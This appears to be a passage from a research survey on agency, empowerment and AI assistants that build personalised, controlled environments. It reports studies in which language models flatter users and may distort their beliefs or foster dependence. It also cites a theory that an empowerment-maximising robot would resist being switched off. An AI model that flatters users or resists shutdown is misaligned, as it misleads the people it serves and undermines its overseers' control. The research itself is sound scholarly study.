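Knowing the rules and the starting state is still not enough for an agent with limited memory or computing power to predict what will happen. Someone who understands how a Rubik's cube turns and has looked at every side usually can't foresee the result of 20 twists. Abel and colleagues similarly point out that a deterministic environment may look random to an agent that remembers only its last five observations. They suggest measuring influence on beliefs or memories instead of actions in such cases.

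At the seminar, Hadi speculated that an agent with a perfect model of its world might have maximal empowerment and zero plasticity. Abel added that if no agent can have the right model, every agent has to keep some plasticity. If everything in an environment followed from one person's choices, she could come close to Hadi's extreme case once she had learned how the environment worked.

### Childhood and caregiving

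Gopnik connected the two measures to a pattern she sees across many kinds of organisms, where the young have high plasticity and low empowerment and adults have the reverse. Humans are the most dramatic example, with a long childhood and large brains that learn quickly. Young brains form huge numbers of connections and later prune them, while adult brains are fast and efficient but less able to change. She mentioned chickens as a possible exception, since they start with fixed reflexes and become more flexible as they learn.

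The theorem doesn't explain this pattern. If people are far below the bound, adults can gain empowerment without losing plasticity, so they must lose it for some other reason, perhaps because keeping a brain changeable takes resources. Gopnik's description also fits the plasticity of brains better than the plasticity of behaviour. A newborn's brain changes rapidly in response to what she sees and hears, but she can do very little. The influence of her observations on her actions can't exceed the entropy of those actions, so she might have less plasticity than an adult by the behavioural measure.

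Gopnik also proposed that a caregiver is an agent trying to maximise another agent's empowerment over a long period. On this view, a parent both keeps a child alive and expands what the child will eventually be able to do. The assistants developed by Du, Myers and their colleagues, by contrast, raised a person's influence within a single task. A parent who ties her daughter's shoelaces gets the girl out of the house sooner, but spending ten minutes letting her try may leave her with more options for years.

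This kind of help depends on plasticity, since a child who never responded to experience would gain nothing from the practice. A caregiver therefore needs some idea of how the child learns, but the usual calculation of empowerment takes the agent's abilities as given. Gopnik made this proposal in discussion, without an experiment to support it. She noted that caregiving is almost completely absent from formal work in cognitive science, economics and political science.

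She connected both ideas to empowerment gain, which Yiu and colleagues say motivates children. Abel suspected that children gain empowerment mainly while their plasticity and empowerment are both low, when they can increase one without giving up the other.

### Internal models and goals

Hadi's main objection was that both measures describe only behaviour and leave out the agent's internal model, which it can use to predict events and try out actions in its head. He cited the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who argued in 1943 that organisms carry a "small-scale model" of the world and can use it to prepare for situations before they arise. If two people responded to a fire alarm in exactly the same way, one because she imagined the fire and the other out of habit, they would have the same plasticity.

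Abel accepted that the framework has this gap. He said that plasticity and empowerment are meant to be only part of an account of agency, and that models are present implicitly, since an agent probably needs a good model to have much influence. This defence is reasonable for capable agents in complicated worlds, but a good model isn't always necessary. A toddler, for example, can control a television with a remote without knowing how it works.

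The omission of goals is harder to defend if the two measures are supposed to define agency. Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and its empowerment are both above zero. But a pond and the air above it influence each other's temperature, and both temperatures also fluctuate for other reasons, so the pond would be an agent by this definition. If agency means forming purposes and acting on them, two-way influence may be necessary but can't be sufficient.

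Abel suggested treating reward as a special part of what the agent observes and measuring how strongly the agent responds to it. He conceded that this wouldn't show whether the agent's influence and adaptation serve a goal, and said he didn't yet have a full answer.

Hadi proposed letting goals emerge from the pattern of influence instead of assuming them. Abel found this attractive but raised a problem from inverse reinforcement learning, where any behaviour is consistent with many goals, including the trivial goal of doing exactly what the agent did. He cited 2017 work by Amin, Jiang and Singh showing that a researcher who can intervene often enough can rule out most of these goals. For a person, this would mean repeatedly changing her circumstances and observing which outcomes she still tries to bring about.

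## Whether perfect control of a personalised environment is agency

Engineers could in principle build a closed, personalised environment around one person, in which everything that happens depends on her actions or preferences. Nobody has built one, but two common aims for AI assistants lead towards it. An assistant that maximises her empowerment has a reason to remove whatever makes the results of her actions less reliable, which can include other people. An assistant that satisfies her preferences has a reason to act before she asks. Someone who had mastered a rich closed environment could have more empowerment than any politician or parent, but it is much less clear that she would have more agency.

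### The case that control is agency

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines agency as making a difference. An agent must have at least two policies, and the channel from its choice of policy to the future outside it must have a capacity above zero. The paper checks this on a small simulated system that keeps changing but allows only one action. Empowerment is zero over one, two and three steps, because the system has no choice that could affect what happens. By this standard, someone whose every action had a different and certain result would clearly count as an agent.

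*Active Inference* uses channel capacity to grade agency. Its example is a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze, with cheese in one randomly chosen arm and an electric shock in the other. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Once it enters an arm, it can never leave and keeps getting whatever it found there. At the start, left and right offer the same odds of cheese, so the agent can't tell their results apart and they count as one action. Visiting the cue is a second, which gives the agent log₂ 2 = 1 bit of empowerment. The researchers call this intermediate agency. After visiting the cue, the agent can predict a different result for each of its three actions, so it has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, or high agency. Inside an arm it has 0 bits, because it can no longer change what it gets.

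An agent that gets cheese for the rest of its life therefore has the same grade as one that gets shocks. The grade also depends on what the agent senses. A standard software version of the maze has 24 possible observations, and each action leads to different ones, so the agent would get the highest grade before learning anything.

The paper defines agency separately from this number. An agent, by its definition, acts on its own beliefs and desires, chooses rationally in light of them, and does so in a way an observer can explain. Someone in a closed environment could do all of that. For example, she could want the garden to bloom in January, know which gesture makes it bloom, and make the gesture.

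In *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, Guckelsberger and Salge offer a reason why control might matter to the agent itself. They start from Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke's complaint that designers give robots their goals, so nothing is at stake for the robots. Food and danger matter to a living thing because it has to keep itself going. Guckelsberger and Salge argue that empowerment could play the same role in a machine. It depends only on the agent's own body and surroundings, and it reaches zero exactly when the agent can no longer do anything to recover. They propose zero empowerment as an alternative definition of death. A switched-off robot may have a full battery, but it has no empowerment. A robot that tried to maintain its empowerment would therefore resist being switched off.

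Guckelsberger and Salge say that an agent's concerns are genuine only if its existence is precarious, and that maximising empowerment doesn't by itself make it so. On this theory, a person in a perfect environment, where nothing could harm her, would keep her control but lose the precariousness that made it matter. She might still be in danger from outside, for example if the electricity failed, but she could do nothing about it from inside.

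*Personal Universes* (Yampolskiy, 2019) proposes giving each person such a world, a separate simulated universe that an AI keeps adjusting to that person's values. Yampolskiy's reason is that an AI meant to serve all of humanity has to combine conflicting preferences, and he doubts that anyone can do this without sacrificing some people's interests. A universe could include danger, competition and failure for anyone who wanted them, and an "undo button" for regrettable actions. Its other inhabitants could be characters without inner lives. Users could visit each other's universes, and two people could share one if they accepted a less perfect fit and kept the option of a "divorce".

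Yampolskiy's case for the proposal is that people would be satisfied and would not get in each other's way, and he assumes that the AI already knows what each person values. The argument about agency comes from Dan Faggella, a writer he quotes, who reasons that complete freedom implies control over one's environment. In a shared world, that control threatens the freedom of others, a conflict that separate worlds would remove.

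Yampolskiy overstates his case when he claims that his solution is strictly better for everyone except people who want other people's values to be less well served. Someone who wants her brother's company, or a clean river in her home town, would get only an imitation of it. He does say that researchers should study how living in a "fake" world affects well-being, even if its inhabitants can't tell the difference.

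### Obedience, anticipation and display

Discussions of perfect environments often confuse three designs that provide very different amounts of empowerment. The example of a heating dial with four settings is enough to distinguish them.

| Environment | What happens when she turns the dial | Influence on what she feels | Influence on the house | Does she get the warmth she wants? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
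| Obedient | The house changes to one of four temperatures | 2 bits | 2 bits | Yes |
| Anticipating | Nothing, because the house has already chosen the temperature she wants | 0 bits | 0 bits | Yes |
| Display-only | A suit makes her feel one of four temperatures, while the house stays cold | 2 bits | 0 bits | Only as a sensation |

The owner of the anticipating house may be completely satisfied but has no influence, as in the arm of the maze with the cheese. The owner of the display-only house has maximum empowerment under the 2005 definition, which measures influence on a sensor, but none under a definition that measures influence on the temperature of the house.

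An environment that obeys its user's commands can start to anticipate them without anyone noticing. An AI that keeps adjusting a universe to its user's values, as Yampolskiy proposes, would get better at predicting her requests. She would use her controls less and less, and eventually the designers could disconnect them without making her less satisfied. Disconnecting them would remove all her empowerment, but the designers would miss this if they measured only satisfaction.

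*The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) describes an early form of this. It argues that generative AI increasingly "intercepts" people's initiatives, for instance by choosing a dish, an outfit or a partner for them. In a more ordinary example, an assistant tells someone when to leave for a meeting, so she never opens her calendar, her email or a map, though the paper admits that this may spare her many distractions. It also cites a definition under which an assistant should choose actions that avoid surprising the user. It points out that a human secretary has a position of her own, whereas an AI assistant exists only in relation to its user. The paper is philosophical and has no data on whether people lose anything.

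*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) would deny agency to the owner of a house that perfectly anticipates her. It requires that the available state doesn't fully determine the action, and that the action changes what happens next beyond what the state already predicts. Her dial fails the second requirement. The first is harder to accept, because a father who is certain to catch his falling child still acts. The paper also requires that uncertainty about the future given the past differs from uncertainty about the past given the future. If every action in a perfectly controlled environment had one result, and every result revealed exactly what came before, both uncertainties would be zero, and complete control would rule out agency on a technicality. This condition comes from a comparison with a swinging double pendulum, which is a weak basis for judging whether a person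 has agency.

Brincker (2021), in *What happens to our agency as smart spaces and AI driven affordances*, observes that people used to meet goal-directed systems only as other people and animals, but that such systems are now part of rooms and screens that don't look like agents. The owner of an anticipating environment may believe that she is alone in a world that responds to her, while a company's software pursues its own targets and influences what she does.

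### The argument that control is not enough

The case against perfect control exists in pieces, by writers with different concerns. What follows is a reconstruction of the whole.

1. In a closed personalised environment, everything that happens follows from one person's actions or preferences.
2. Once she knows how it works, nothing in it can surprise her or show her that she was wrong.
3. Nobody in it can refuse her, and nothing she does there affects anyone else.
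4. Agency requires purposes that a person can test and revise against something that doesn't depend on her.
5. She therefore lacks agency in that environment, however much empowerment she has.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. He expected most people to refuse it. He argued that people want to do things as well as experience doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in contact with a reality that people didn't make.

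Nozick's machine is a poor analogy for an obedient environment, though, because its users choose a programme in advance and then live through it, so nothing they seem to do inside has any effect. A person could refuse the machine because it would take away her control, yet gladly accept a universe that obeyed her. Nozick also imagined a "result machine" that would produce in the real world whatever difference someone wanted to make. It is the anticipating house on a larger scale, and he thought it would still fail to satisfy people's desire to live their lives themselves.

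At the seminar on plasticity, Alison Gopnik said, in Hadi's paraphrase, that maximising empowerment leads to a static equilibrium, "like a deterministic casino". A gambler who knows the result of every bet can win whenever she likes and has little reason to keep playing. Gopnik was explaining why children move on from toys they have mastered. Her remark is about motivation rather than agency, since a bored person can still be an agent.

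The sociologist Hartmut Rosa comes closer to the claim that people need something independent. According to *Control Everything*, the Los Angeles Review of Books' review of his book *The Uncontrollability of the World*, Rosa thinks that things must be "semi-controllable" to move us, and that they lose this power once we control them completely. He adds that their resistance must be a force of its own and "more than just contingency", so a random fault in the gambler's casino wouldn't be enough.

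Delacroix and Veale, in *Smart technologies and our sense of self*, make a similar point about ethics. People often question an accepted practice because it causes friction, as when a guest can't get her wheelchair through the door. If software removed all such friction before anyone noticed it, people might have fewer occasions to ask whether their practices were right. In their view, an optimally personalised world might never call for action in the philosopher Hannah Arendt's sense of beginning something new among other people.

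Premise 2 is weaker than it looks. It relies on the result that plasticity is zero in a fully known world, but people have limited memory and computing power, so they may not fully know even a world they control. Yampolskiy quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who imagines simulated beings asking for a proof that P ≠ NP, an open conjecture about the limits of computation. The environment can supply a proof only if one exists. Mathematical truth doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so even the owner of a sealed universe can learn from mathematics that she was wrong.

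The argument depends mainly on premise 4, which common definitions of agency don't include. According to *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), typical views in biology and philosophy describe agency as the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. They also require the system to have a boundary with its surroundings and its own goals or norms. Someone with perfect control of her environment can have goals and reach them, but she might not clearly meet the boundary requirement. If every object moved as she wished, she would control the room much as she controls her hand, and it would be hard to say where she ended and her surroundings began.

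A person with perfect control of a personalised environment probably still has agency. A woodcarver alone in a workshop where every tool works perfectly, for example, still forms purposes and carries them out. But the person's agency seems narrow, because it excludes every purpose that involves other people or the world outside.

### Two rooms compared

In a closed room, a woman can choose any of four films, and the one she chooses always plays. That gives her log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. In an open room, at a village meeting, she can argue for any of eight projects. The villagers adopt hers 70% of the time and otherwise pick one of the other seven at random. Her empowerment there is 1.28 bits, so an assistant that maximises empowerment would take her to the films.

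Individual power, which adds up how reliably she could attain each of many goals, can favour either room. If every film and every project is on the list of goals, it is 2 bits in the closed room for any exponent ζ. In the open room it is

log₂ (8 × 0.7^ζ) = 3 − 0.515ζ

The closed room scores higher than the open room when the exponent ζ is above about 1.94, and lower when ζ is below that. At Heitzig and Potham's suggested exponent of 2, the closed room scores only 0.03 bits higher.

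The table also includes a version in which the woman can argue again at a second meeting if the first picks the wrong project. She then gets her way 91% of the time (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7).

| | Closed room | Open room | Open room with a second meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 2 bits | 1.28 bits | at least 2.31 bits |
| Individual power, ζ = 1.5 | 2 bits | 2.23 bits | 2.80 bits |
| Individual power, ζ = 2 | 2 bits | 1.97 bits | 2.73 bits |

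One chance to respond to a setback is enough to reverse the ranking by empowerment. Many uncertain undertakings that people value, such as raising a child, give them thousands of such chances. A calculation that treats such an undertaking as a single action, with no chance to respond, will overrate the closed room by comparison.

If all the woman's goals are village projects, she can't attain any of them in the closed room, so the sum inside the logarithm is zero and the comparison no longer depends on the exponent. But if she cares only about films, she can't attain any of her goals at the meeting. Individual power is higher in the open room when she can attain her goals there, and it has no term for the value of openness itself.

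Whether she attains her goals also depends on how they are worded. A simulation could show her the village with its new bridge whenever she liked. That would be enough if her goal is to see the bridge, but not if it is for her neighbours to be able to cross the river.

### Reasons to value uncertain outcomes

Perhaps uncertain influence is valuable because people learn from it. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) list seven dimensions of agency: learning, representing the world, having goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning and acting independently. They argue that every action is also an experiment, because its outcome may not match what the agent expected. In a fully mastered environment, every outcome would match. On their view, agents can have more or less of each dimension, so a person in that environment would lose the use of their capacity to learn but keep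 the other six.

People can learn from only some kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a vending machine fails at random 30% of the time, and a friend declines 30% of dinner invitations. The machine's failures are noise, so once a customer knows the failure rate, she learns nothing from further failures. The friend, unlike the machine, is independent and has her own circumstances and purposes. She works late on some days and dislikes one of the other guests, and someone who finds this out can invite her at better times.

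Neither empowerment nor plasticity separates noise from independence. Empowerment treats both as interference, and plasticity counts a response to either.

Learning is a limited argument for uncertainty, because successful learning turns uncertainty into control. If learning were the only reason to value the friend's independence, that independence would lose its value once she became predictable. A closed environment could also keep supplying new puzzles. Learning is a good reason to want new things to master, but it doesn't show that some things should stay beyond one's control.

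A better reason is that some goods exist only if another person could have withheld them. A marriage proposal to someone who can't refuse gets no real answer. Programming a character to refuse at random 30% of the time would create the same uncertainty, but it wouldn't help, because the suitor wants a decision that reflects what the other person thinks of him. This reason doesn't apply to tools such as kettles, but it does apply to friendship, love, persuasion and most of politics. Yampolskiy in effect concedes it when he lets two people share a universe even though it fits them less well.

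Other people also have a right to be able to refuse. Even if a woman would be happier with a brother who always agreed with her, nobody would have the right to change him.

Some people have goals that depend on effects beyond themselves, which is a further reason to doubt that perfect control of a closed environment is agency. A nurse who wants patients to recover can't achieve that with simulated patients who feel nothing. A chess player or a woodcarver may lose much less. Empowerment doesn't capture the difference between real and simulated patients if the nurse can't perceive it.

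Responsibility for risk is the least convincing reason. People admire a surgeon who takes responsibility for a dangerous operation, but both she and her patient would welcome an undo button. They value the patient's life and put up with the risk because they have no choice. Promises may be an exception. Nobody would have reason to rely on a promise that the promiser could undo without consequence, so people could not commit themselves if everything had an undo button.

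Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, adds that people partly discover what they value by making decisions. He distinguishes agency, the ability to choose effective means to one's ends, from autonomy, the ownership of one's own judgments. An assistant that frames every choice could raise agency while reducing autonomy, which he calls "autocomplete for life". In one of his examples, many employees in Europe and the United States had little to decide about retirement for much of the twentieth century because they received a workplace pension tied to their salary. When those schemes disappeared, people had to plan for themselves, and Koralus thinks their lack of practice probably made it harder to adapt. The example is plausible, but he doesn't test it, and he accepts that too many decisions can also leave people unable to act.

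### Replies in defence of closed environments

David Chalmers argues in *The Virtual and the Real* (2017) and *Reality+* (2022) that virtual objects are real digital objects, that events in virtual worlds really happen, and that life there can be as valuable as life outside. He also points out that users of virtual reality, unlike those in Nozick's experience machine, make real choices and often share the world with other people.

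If Chalmers is right, a woman who builds a virtual house has influenced something real, and her environment isn't display-only. But his defence works better for a shared virtual world than for a closed one. The objection to a universe of one person is that nobody else is in it, which would be equally true of a physical universe with one person.

Another reply is that designers can add difficulty. Games already have opponents, hidden rules and the possibility of failure. The star machines also showed that people are more willing to choose randomness for play than for work. A chess program provides something independent of the user. She may have asked for the game, but she doesn't decide the program's moves, and she can learn from losing.

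Difficulty that a system adapts to the player is less independent of her. Suppose the system always adjusts its strength so that she wins half her games. After a year of practice she still wins half, because her effort doesn't affect how often she wins. She also can't judge her skill from her results, which reflect only the adjustment, unless the system shows her the level she has reached. A designer who wants players to learn from the difficulty has to keep some of it fixed even when they would prefer it changed, and to that extent the environment is no longer closed.

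Freedom to leave is the most effective reply. If the room with the films has a door to the village meeting, and the horizon is long enough to include both, the woman's options combine. Shannon's formula for a sender who can use either of two channels gives

log₂ (2² + 2^1.28) = 2.68 bits

This is more than either room provides alone. Her individual power with an exponent of 2 also rises, to 2.99 bits. Someone who spends her evenings in a room she controls perfectly and her days among other people therefore loses nothing by either measure.

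But she has to know about the door and be able to want to use it. Yampolskiy suggests that users should probably "forget" that they are in a simulation, so that they don't start to feel that nothing outside their own minds is real. The door would still be there, but she would have no reason to look for it. She would have 2.68 bits of empowerment in principle but believe she had 2. An environment that shapes its owner's preferences could have the same effect by making her lose interest in everything outside.

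*If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (Felipe De Brigard, 2010) reversed Nozick's thought experiment by telling students that they were already in a machine and asking whether they wanted to leave. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay, compared with 50% of those told they were really rich artists in Monaco and 87% of those told they would wake up in a high-security prison. De Brigard concluded that people's refusal to enter the machine partly reflects status quo bias, a preference for whatever life they already have.

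These answers weaken the argument from intuition, but they don't show that people are indifferent to reality. Although the same bias would make students reluctant to leave the machine, about half chose to leave for a life they knew nothing about. The experiments also concerned programmed experiences, so they provide little evidence about an environment that the user controls.

### What current AI assistants do

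The most direct evidence on assistants comes from Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*. They define human agency as a person's capacity to willfully shape her future by acting in her environment, and tested 20 language models on six kinds of behaviour that they think support it. For each kind, one model wrote 3,000 candidate messages from imaginary users, and the researchers narrowed these down to 500. Another model scored each reply out of ten, deducting points for each fault. In the tests of learning, for example, the assistant loses seven points if it gives the solution to a student who asked for help but not to be told the answer.

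| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for information that the request leaves out | 12.8% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Accepting a user's unusual values | 41.6% |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false statement in the user's message | 30.7% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major life decision to the user | 38.7% |
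| Encourage learning | Guiding the user without giving the answer | 30.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to become, say, the user's partner or financial adviser | 37.2% |

The average over all six was about 32%. Scores differed widely between developers. Anthropic's models had the highest average for leaving decisions to the user, at 60.7%, and the lowest for accepting unusual values, at 23.3%. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.9% on clarifying questions, while 12 of the 20 models scored below 10%. Almost any addition to the user's message lowered that version's score.

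Sturgeon and colleagues also had 468 people rate 900 of the replies. The scoring model's agreement with the average human rating was 0.58, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Individual people's agreement with the average of the other raters was 0.32, so the model tracked typical opinion fairly well, but people differ a lot about what supports agency. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones. The benchmark also scores single replies to imaginary users, so it can't show whether anyone's agency rose or fell.

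Its scoring nevertheless favours one side of the argument about control, because an assistant that behaved like an obedient environment would fail on three of the six behaviours. Two of these earn points when the assistant declines what the user asks for, and the third when it contradicts her. The researchers accept that this is debatable, and that some users could reasonably prefer an assistant with lower scores. Someone who knows her question is vague may want a best guess instead of a question in return.

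Flattery is the clearest case of an assistant removing resistance. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. It also reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Participants who received flattering replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those replies as better and trusted the model more. The experiments measured people's intentions shortly afterwards, so they don't show how long the effect lasts.

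Serious cases seem to be rare in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, replace her own value judgments or lead her to act against her values. They found severe potential for this in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, with higher rates on topics such as relationships. Users tended to give better ratings to conversations with more potential for harm, so a company that trained its assistant on such ratings could make the problem worse without noticing. The researchers measured only potential, and couldn't follow users to see what they did next.

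Evidence on personalised persuasion is less settled. Koralus worries that if everyone receives different advice in a different frame, people will have no shared experience to compare and criticise. His argument draws on nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented, but he also mentions an analysis that found no evidence that nudges work after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Personalised framing by an AI may be more effective than a standard warning label, but that needs separate evidence.

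All of these systems are far from a closed environment. An assistant controls a small part of what its user perceives. It makes mistakes, sometimes refuses requests, and follows rules and habits from its developer and training, so it is neither fully obedient nor free of outside influence. A user's environment comes closest to being closed on a single matter, as when someone discusses a quarrel only with an assistant that always takes her side. She will still have to deal with the other person, who wasn't part of that conversation and may see the quarrel differently.
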